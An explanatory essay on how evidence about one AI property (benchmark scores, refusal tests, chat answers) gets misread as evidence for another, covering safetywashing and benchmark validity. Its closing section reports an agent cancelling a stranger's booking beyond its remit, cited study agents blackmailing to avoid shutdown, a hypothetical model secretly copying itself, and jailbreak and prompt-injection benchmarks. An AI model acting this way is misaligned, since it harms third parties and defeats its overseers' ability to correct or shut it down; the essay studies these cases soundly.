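# How assurance about one AI component gets misread as assurance about another

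## What an assurance claim covers, and when it is evidence for something else

An assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a named subject has a named property under stated conditions. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make such claims about their models, and people who buy, regulate or invest in AI rely on them. Suppose a company writes of its chatbot that "the model passed our safety tests", and a parent reads this as "the product is safe for my child". Both statements may be true, but if the tests checked whether the model gives instructions for making nerve agents, passing them is little evidence that the product is safe for a lonely thirteen-year-old who talks to it every night for six months.

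Developers make many of their claims in two kinds of document. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release; developers call a shorter version a model card. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent a named harm, such as a filter on the model's answers, monitoring, or restricted access.

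### The five parts of a claim

A claim, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. They are writing about the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Object and property are two of the things a reader has to know before the claim means anything definite. The conditions, the evidence and the period are the others. With an invented test result, the company's claim and the parent's reading compare like this:

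| Part | What the company tested | What the parent understands |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and version | Version 2.1 of the model, without filters or tools | The app on the child's phone, whatever version it runs |
| Property | Refuses requests for weapons instructions | Does a child no harm |
| Conditions | Single questions in English from adult testers | Long private conversations with a thirteen-year-old |
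| Evidence | 980 refusals in 1,000 requests | "Safety tests", of unknown kind and number |
| Period | Two weeks in March, before release | As long as the child uses the app |

A change in any one row makes a different claim, and the company's evidence may leave that other claim wide open.

The subject of an assurance claim is the component and version that were tested. An AI product has several components: the model, perhaps a filter, the tools the model can use, and the environment it runs in. A result for the bare model covers only the model. The version matters as much, because many applications run on a model that another company maintains. As Lee and colleagues point out, that company can update the model outside the application owner's control. The tested configuration may therefore no longer exist by the time anyone reads the results, so a claim also needs to state the period it covers.

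*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) puts safety arguments into formal logic so that software could spot bad reasoning in them. It treats "safe" as a relation between a system and a condition. If a system is safe without qualification, it is safe under condition 1, but the reverse inference is invalid. Anyone who shortens a test result to fit a headline is liable to make that reverse inference.

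The evidence is part of the claim because it determines how strong a statement the developer can justify. If a model refuses twenty harmful requests out of twenty, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it refuses a thousand out of a thousand, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. "It refused every request we tried" is true in both cases. The remaining parts of the claim (subject, version, property, conditions and period) make up its scope.

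### What "safety", "alignment" and "integrity" can mean

The property causes the most trouble because the words for it can mean so many things. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), reviews how researchers and institutes use the term "AI safety" and finds no consensus on its meaning. Some people mean preventing any harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Others mean preventing catastrophic risks from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline applied to aircraft and nuclear plants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broadest meaning because they think efforts to prevent harm should compete on their merits. That may well be the best way to define a research field, but a company that has tested for one catastrophic risk has not thereby tested for the other harms the definition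 includes.

Other papers define safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" only for avoiding unintended harm, to separate it from security. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* proposes defining it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and takes seriously the common reply that whether an AI is safe depends on where and how people use it. Under that definition, it is hard to call a model safe or unsafe without specifying its use. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not settle the definition either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures the property it is named after.

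Developers usually distinguish misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is a safeguard against misuse, but it would do little about a model that quietly deletes the files it is supposed to repair.

"Alignment" has at least as many meanings as "safety". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort them by what people want to align, and to what. The first, task reliability, means that a model's measurable behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The second, social judiciousness, means that an AI in real use meets some outside moral or social standard. The third, takeover avoidance, concerns what very capable future systems will try to bring about, and whether that includes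 taking control from humans. A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, is aligned in the first sense but may be badly misaligned in the second.

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on "alignment" in one sense isn't necessarily progress in the others. Their example is the effort to stop models from making things up, which makes models more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But someone worried about takeover can object to it because it makes the model more competent, if nothing else has made the model's aims safer. So the same evidence can count for "alignment" in one sense and mildly against it in another.

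"Misalignment" also has two senses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes departure from a specified target, whether or not harm follows, from behaviour that has harmful results. A model that ignores its instructions but happens to cause no harm is misaligned only in the first sense. The paper argues for fixing the target in advance, since otherwise people can decide afterwards, based on the outcome, what the system was "supposed" to do.

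"Integrity" has three common but very different meanings. In computer security, it means that nobody has altered a file or message without permission. In safety engineering, an "integrity level" grades how dependable a safety function has to be; Yuan and colleagues found the term among the most frequent in a European air traffic safety case. When applied to a person or company, it means honesty. A firm that advertises the integrity of its models could mean any of these.

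### Why readers slide from one claim to another

Psychologists met this problem early because they too measure things that nobody can see. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the name "jingle fallacy" to Edward Thorndike's 1904 book on mental measurement. The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. In 1927 Truman Kelley described the converse, the jangle fallacy, which is the assumption that one thing is two because it has two names. His examples were "intelligence" and "achievement".

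The jingle fallacy seems to be common even among specialists in measurement. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) used a language model to turn the questions and labels of 459 personality scales into vectors, lists of numbers that are closer together when the meanings are more similar. They found 340 pairs of scales with similar labels but dissimilar questions, which are candidates for the jingle fallacy, against 164 candidates for the jangle fallacy. For example, two scales called "orderliness" ask about different things, one about leaving a mess in one's room and the other about disliking routine. The counts depend on the threshold for "similar", which Wulff and Mata admit is arbitrary, and in most of the 340 pairs the labels were near-synonyms rather than identical. According to *Beyond redundancy*,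 a recent paper on the same problem, psychologists have nevertheless worried more about the jangle fallacy, partly because standard statistical tools are good at finding duplicates.

The halo effect, which needs no shared word, is the tendency to let one good or bad impression colour judgments of unrelated qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Halo Effect*. They showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute videotaped interview with a college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. Half saw him answer warmly, saying that he enjoyed class discussion and trusted his students. The other half saw him answer the same questions coldly, saying for instance that he gave weekly quizzes because students would not otherwise do the reading. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm version scored 5.48 on average and the cold version 3.18.

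The acting was meant to have that effect, but the ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent also differed. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, while the overwhelming majority of the second disliked it. To check whether he had simply smiled more when playing the warm teacher, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. Most of the students asked in the main experiment denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them like him less.

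These were students judging a teacher, and it is only a reasonable guess that the same thing happens when an investor reads about an AI company with a reputation for caution. Earlier studies had found that people who rate someone highly on one trait also rate that person highly on others. Nisbett and Wilson warn that this alone doesn't prove that one rating influences another, because good qualities may really go together.

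The third source of error lies in arguments. Equivocation, in the definition of the textbook chapter *Fallacy Round-Up*, occurs when a keyword has two or more senses in the same argument and the argument seems to succeed only because of the shift. For example: this model is safe; a safe product is suitable for children; so this product is suitable for children. "Safe" means "refuses weapons requests" in the first premise and something much larger in the second. (The argument also swaps "model" for "product" on the way.)

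Professional safety engineers also make this kind of mistake. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers read three real safety cases, two for European air traffic control and one for a Swiss radioactive waste store. They then listed 33 fallacies in eight groups, placing equivocation among the "linguistic fallacies" with ambiguity and vagueness. The reviewers found four misleading uses of language in one air traffic case, six in the other, and none in the waste case, though these counts do not separate equivocation from plain ambiguity. In the case with four, the reviewers flagged two passages each with no overlap, so even people looking for misleading language had trouble agreeing on where it was.

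A different flaw was far more common in that case, which argued for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically. In 16 of its 29 fallacies, the evidence did not support the claim it was cited for. For instance, four premises were meant to show that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them established only that someone had specified various aspects of the training. Training can be specified without being valid, and this mistake did not depend on an ambiguous word.

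More exact labels would help prevent the jingle fallacy and equivocation. They would probably do less to prevent the halo effect, since the Michigan students knew what "accent" meant.

### Trust in a particular contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful way to describe what goes wrong in all these cases. In its account, trusting an AI model always means trusting it to uphold a particular "contract", meaning any behaviour the person is counting on, such as scoring loan applications correctly or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Because a model can be trustworthy to the first of these contracts but not the second, the paper requires the contract to be made explicit before any discussion of trust.

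Trust can also succeed by accident, so Jacovi and colleagues add a causal condition: trust in a contract is warranted only if the model's ability to keep that contract causes the trust. To test this, one can measure how much people trust the model, make the model worse or better at keeping the contract, and measure their trust again. If their trust does not change, something else was causing it. The condition is needed because, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes, a belief that an AI will keep its contract may be unrelated to how trustworthy the AI is.

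If the company made its chatbot much worse for children but left its refusals of weapons requests alone, the test result would be the same, and so would the parent's confidence. By this standard, that confidence was unwarranted all along, even if the chatbot is fine for children.

### When a pass on one test is evidence about something else

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate unwarranted trust with a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. A polished interface does not make predictions accurate, but they concede that the two tend to occur together, because a large budget pays for both. Someone who knows nothing else about two products and picks the one with the more polished interface will, on average, do slightly better than chance. Evidence about one property can therefore bear on another, and a small calculation gives a rough sense of how much.

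Suppose there are 1,000 developers, half of them careful and half careless. Careful developers pass test A 90% of the time, and careless ones pass it 60% of the time. A customer cares about a different property, B, which holds for the products of 70% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones. Assume also that A and B are independent given carefulness. Among careful developers, the products of those who pass A are no more likely to have B than the products of those who fail, and the same is true among careless developers. Any connection between A and B is therefore due to the developer's carefulness.

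Before seeing a test result, the customer should expect B in 350 products from careful developers (70% of 500) and 150 from careless ones (30% of 500). That is 500 in 1,000, or 50%.

Of the developers who pass, 450 are careful and 300 are careless, so the probability that a developer who passes is careful is 450/750, or 60%. B holds for 70% of the careful developers (315) and 30% of the careless ones (90), for a total of 405 out of 750, or 54%.

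A pass on A has raised the probability of B from 50% to 54%. In symbols, with C for "careful":

P(B | A) − P(B) = [P(C | A) − P(C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)] = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04

The rise is so small because it is the product of two fractions, one for how well the test indicates carefulness and one for how well carefulness indicates B, and both are mediocre signs. Even a perfect test of carefulness could not lift the figure above 70%, because B holds for only 70% of careful developers. A customer who already knows that a developer is careful learns nothing about B from the pass.

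The evidence justifies the customer's move from 50% to 54%, so a customer who moves from 50% to 80% has added 26 percentage points too many. This excess is called spillover. When evidence for one claim raises belief in another, spillover is the part of the rise that the evidence does not warrant.

With other numbers, passing A can be strong evidence for B. If careful developers passed A 90% of the time and careless ones 10%, and B held at the same rates for the two groups, a pass would raise the probability of B from 50% to 82%. So inferring one good quality from another is sometimes reasonable.

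A pass can also be evidence against B. Suppose the original figures hold but the test is voluntary. Every careless developer takes it, to have something to show customers, and 60% of them pass. Only four in nine careful developers take it, and 90% of those pass, so 40% of all careful developers end up with a pass. The test is as hard as before, but the 500 developers who pass now consist of 200 careful and 300 careless ones. B holds for 140 of those 200 and 90 of those 300, which is 230 out of 500, or 46%. A customer who sees the pass should therefore think B slightly *less* likely than before seeing it. Something like this may happen with trust seals on websites.

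All these figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones for AI developers. But the example shows why Jacovi and colleagues are right to want a causal connection and not just a correlation. The 54% was a reasonable inference, but it depended on who was taking the test. Once a pass becomes valuable in itself, developers have a reason to obtain it without becoming more careful, and the correlation can shrink or reverse even if the test stays the same.

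### What a bridging argument has to supply

Anyone who uses evidence for one claim to support a second should give a bridging argument, which explains why the evidence also bears on the second claim. Yuan and colleagues show how easily this argument gets left out. "System x is like system y, and y is safe, so x is safe" lacks the premise that the differences between x and y are minor. They mention that the Ariane 5 rocket may have been lost in 1996 because its safety case used this kind of reasoning. Stating the premise does not make it true, but it does give a reviewer something to check.

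The calculation above suggests that the argument should also name what connects the two properties, whether that is a common cause, such as a careful developer, or a common mechanism inside the model. It should indicate roughly how strongly that cause or mechanism is linked to each property, ideally using cases where somebody has measured both. It should also explain how the evidence was produced, including who chose the test, whether others declined to take it, and whether failures would have come to light.

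The evidence also has to fit the conditions and the period of the second claim. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind any use of test data to support trust in a contract. The data must represent the situations in which people will rely on the model. Those situations must not change much over time. A good score must imply that the model can meet the contract, and a bad score must imply that it can't. They doubt that this last assumption can ever hold completely for a word like "fairness", which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once. A claim that a system is "safe for a child" is not much simpler to measure.

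For the chatbot, the company might argue that training the model to refuse weapons requests also taught it to respond well when a child talks about self-harm. That mechanism could be real, but to support it the company would need results from a fair number of models showing that those better at one behaviour are also better at the other. It would also need some reason to think that the pattern holds over months of conversation with a thirteen-year-old, in the version of the app that the child has. Testing the app on conversations like the child's would probably take less work than gathering this evidence.

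## Safety benchmarks whose scores track general ability

A test can measure something other than the property in its name. Developers test language models for bias with BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question that tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. BBQ also has "disambiguated" questions, which supply the missing fact (say, that Maria can lift more than John), so the model only has to read carefully.

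A more capable model reads better, so it will usually score higher on BBQ's disambiguated questions even if nobody has worked on its biases. BBQ includes those questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Yet *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, have used the disambiguated questions as a measure of safety. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

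### Measuring the overlap with ability

To find out how common the problem was, Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering such things as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that none would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then gave them the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

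capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across all twelve benchmarks, because models that did well on one tended to do well on the rest.

The next step was to compare the capability score with each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that a higher score meant safer. For this they used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

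ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on ability and B, A, C, E, D on safety. Four models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, reversed rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give a value near zero.

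| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering from the fact supplied | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
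| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with the capability score about as closely as the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admission tests, correlate with each other (81.5%). Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of safety benchmarks capture general ability. They call this a jangle, because general ability is also being called "safety".

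WMDP scores track general ability as closely as any in the table, but they get worse as ability rises. A developer cannot improve them simply by building a more capable model, so the benchmark is of little use for safetywashing. The result also shows why Ren and colleagues reject the idea that models become safer overall as they become more capable. Gaining knowledge raises a model's TruthfulQA score, but it also makes the model more useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

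These correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 92%, and a correlation of 30% has one of about −10% to 62%. Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, though several came from the same families. The models also varied widely in size, starting at half a billion parameters. The smallest probably failed at nearly everything, which would raise the correlations.

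### What it would take for BBQ to measure bias

Whether BBQ measures bias is a question of construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the steps that a sound test needs. Its makers start from a loose everyday concept, choose a precise definition that suits their purpose, build the test to fit that definition, and only then collect scores. "Bias" is a loose concept. In BBQ it means, roughly, choosing stereotyped answers to short written questions, and a BBQ score on its own is evidence only of that.

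*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several kinds of construct validity. BBQ clearly has face validity, since its questions look like questions about bias. Content validity requires a test to cover all the important aspects of its subject. BBQ covers nine categories of bias, but a model can also be biased when it writes a reference or ranks job applicants, which BBQ's multiple-choice questions don't test. Ecological validity concerns whether the test resembles real use, and predictive validity concerns whether the score forecasts later behaviour. To establish them for BBQ, someone would have to check whether models with good scores treat real applicants more fairly.

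The other kinds of validity depend on comparing tests. BBQ has convergent validity if models that do well on it also do well on other tests of bias, and discriminant validity if its scores correlate less with scores on tests of other things, such as reasoning. Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted measure of the same property. This is hard to show for any AI benchmark because few if any have been validated well enough to serve as the standard, as Desai and colleagues point out.

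Many benchmark papers give no evidence that their benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" as a typical example. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, not just safety benchmarks, and they are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

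*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports similar problems in its review of 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% (79) had well-grounded definitions, and 68% (143) test a model with single, isolated exchanges. About 79% use pass rates as their main or only measure, and just 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms. A model that fails rarely but catastrophically can therefore outscore one that often gives mildly offensive answers. The review describes its counts as indicative.

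### When a correlation shows that the label is wrong

Some safety properties improve with ability. A model that knows more pharmacology will give fewer dangerous answers about mixing medicines, so a good test of dangerous medical answers should correlate with general knowledge. Such a test is still correctly labelled a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they advise safety researchers to work on something else in such cases, because the problem will probably shrink as models grow.

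A developer whose new model scores higher on a safety benchmark that tracks general ability can truthfully say that the model gives fewer dangerous answers. To claim that its safety work has made progress, the developer also needs to show that the score rose by more than would be expected from the gain in ability. Suppose the old model scored 70 where models of similar ability typically score 71, and the new one scores 86 where models of its ability typically score 85. The score rose 16 points, but 14 of those would be expected from the gain in ability. Only the other 2 could be evidence that the safety work helped, and a difference that small might be noise.

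This subtraction can be unfair to the developer. The companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case "typical for its ability" already includes a good deal of safety work. Base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, offer a partial check. Ren and colleagues found that among base models, scores still correlated with ability at 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench. Alignment training can't explain why some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, a test of "alignment" with human preferences.

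*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows another way a correlation can mislead. It tested ten models in ten languages, and attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47). But when the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03. A model that was unusually good at a particular language was no harder to attack in it. The original correlation came from overall differences between models and between languages, which could have many causes besides ability.

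Sometimes arithmetic alone can show that a label is wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. In the simple case of a model that is always equally confident, with confidence c and accuracy p, it comes to

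(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the squared gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy to a term that depends only on accuracy. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but 99% confident is overconfident, yet it scores only 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Across language models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at only 20.1%.

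BBQ's score can't be taken apart like this, so Desai and colleagues used a statistical test instead. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, and asked of a suspect benchmark whether it agreed more with its own group or with another. Their statistic is

(average strength of correlation with the other group) − (average strength of correlation with its own group)

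A positive result favours relabelling. The result for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) with reasoning as the other group, so BBQ's rankings look more like those of a reasoning test than those of other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, had results between −0.62 and −0.52 against three kinds of ability, which strongly favour keeping its label.

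The BBQ result is persuasive but not conclusive, because bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another. Even if BBQ were the only good one, it would disagree with the rest and might fail. The OR-Bench result may also be partly due to format, since the other benchmarks in its group use the same kind of scoring. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

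The deciding evidence on BBQ comes from its questions, because a model that reasons badly may answer "John" for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Researchers could settle whether the score reflects bias or reasoning by making a model less biased without making it more capable, then improving its reasoning without changing its biases, and seeing which change moved the score. Jacovi and colleagues propose the same kind of causal test for trust. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues ran this experiment.

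### Four tests of "agent safety"

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. The study used up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

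R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, 52.7%. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

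Whether R-Judge appears to track ability also depends on which score is calculated from the same set of answers. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels as safe, correlated at only 0.16.

The benchmarks also ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge's specificity. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries it and fails, so incompetence can raise a model's score. Wang and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as a fault in any one benchmark, since each tests something different, but a buyer who sees only one "agent safety" score could be misled by any of them. Using the same name for these different properties is a jingle fallacy rather than a jangle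 fallacy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends reporting capability, robustness and governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

Wang and colleagues also compared models' general knowledge, measured by MMLU and the science test GPQA, with their behavior on other tests. More knowledgeable models were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they avoided blackmail and leaks less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44) and were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers expanded the group to about 40 models, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, though the uncertainty was too large to establish a real change in either.

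The two studies mostly agree when similar kinds of test are compared, although this result seems to contradict the 2024 finding that safety scores follow ability. Ren and colleagues found the highest correlations for tests in which a model mainly has to know or work out the right answer. R-Judge is a test of that sort, and its main score correlated with knowledge about as strongly. Sycophancy and jailbreak tests measure what a model does when someone flatters or pressures it, and for these Ren and colleagues also found low or negative correlations. They noticed this pattern but warned against relying on it without measuring each benchmark. The studies differ on jailbreaks, where the correlation was clearly negative in 2024 and slightly positive in 2026. The attacks, the models and the measure of ability had all changed, so nobody can say which caused the difference.

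Correlations based on only a few models can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which they took as a sign of a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

Scores on other recent tests of behaviour are also only loosely connected with ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take harmful actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety score and a popular rating of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher on capability than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on safety. Given results like these, a developer cannot use general ability as a bridging argument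 for good behaviour.

### What benchmark developers know about the use of their scores

The people who build safety benchmarks often don't know what happens to the results. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026. One interviewee had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any model developer had adopted it. Without that feedback, he dropped his plan to keep it updated. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it.

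Some of them doubted that the scores meant much. One said that nothing in particular follows from a good or bad result, except that a company can say "oh, my product is okay". He thought companies publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another worried that the benchmarks give model developers themselves "a false sense" of safety.

None of the participants in industry used published benchmarks to decide whether a deployed system was safe. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies rarely publish the results of that work, so outsiders mostly have to judge safety from benchmark scores. The five participants were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and can't represent the whole field, but those in industry described their own employers' practice at first hand.

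## Models called aligned in conversation, then used as agents or in larger systems

In 2026 an Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations, and it cancelled the one held by the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't restore the cancelled place. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell the story from ABC News reports because it happened in ordinary use rather than in a laboratory test.

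The agent ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with information and turns its output into actions. Claude would very probably have said no if someone had asked it in a chat whether it is fair to cancel a stranger's booking to get ahead in a queue. Developers often have good evidence that a model is "aligned" when it answers questions, and other people then assume that whatever they build from it is aligned too.

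### What people mean by an aligned model

Someone who calls a model aligned may mean that its developer trained it on human preferences, that it refuses harmful requests, or that it does not pursue aims its developer and users did not intend. The usual form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A developer can truthfully report having done this training however the model behaves afterward.

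| Meaning of "aligned" | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human preferences | Training records; how often people prefer the model's answers | Behaviour in situations unlike the training prompts |
| Refuses harmful requests | Share of harmful requests refused, in chat or with tools | Behaviour when the request is harmless |
| Pursues no unintended aims | Harmless tasks in which breaking a rule would help | Behaviour when the model does not suspect a test |

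The man's question about the waiting list was harmless, so a perfect score on a refusal test would have been no protection. A perfect score on an agent-safety benchmark such as AgentHarm would not have helped either, because the tasks in such benchmarks are themselves harmful.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "alignment" in a sense close to the last row. In its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), alignment means whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Calling a model aligned in this sense is a large claim, because "reliably" includes situations that nobody has tested.

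### From answers to actions

Many alignment tests work like a questionnaire. The model reads a short description of a situation, then judges an action or picks what it would do. In one item from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model is babysitting and can either expose the child to a potentially lethal situation or keep the child safe and entertained. TrustLLM's developers call it "a comprehensive study of trustworthiness of LLMs" (large language models). They mention that tools raise new concerns, but they don't mention that the results might not apply to agents in general.

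Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that questionnaires lack construct validity as measures of how agents behave. Using them this way assumes that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. The researchers focus on the first assumption, which they consider more neglected.

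A model working as an agent in a scaffold reads very different material from a model answering a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young imagine a questionnaire that tells a model, in a few plain paragraphs, that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, then asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at that company would instead see a cheerful email about an upgrade, some messages about lunch, the fire safety policy and a file on updating models, with no indication that it faced a moral choice. The agent could also do far more than answer yes or no. It would see the result of each step before taking the next, and the scaffold might have it reason, plan and keep notes.

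Some of the paper's evidence is about ability. One simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a scaffold can greatly change a model's output, but a model can get better at puzzles without becoming less honest.

Studies that compare the same requests in chat and in agent use provide more relevant evidence. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found similar results for web-browsing agents. Both studies date from 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that nobody knows how large the gap generally is.

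In a study by Lynch and colleagues, agents with harmless instructions resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown in up to 96% of cases. That was the worst result, not a typical one, but the study concerns unintended aims, which refusal tests don't measure.

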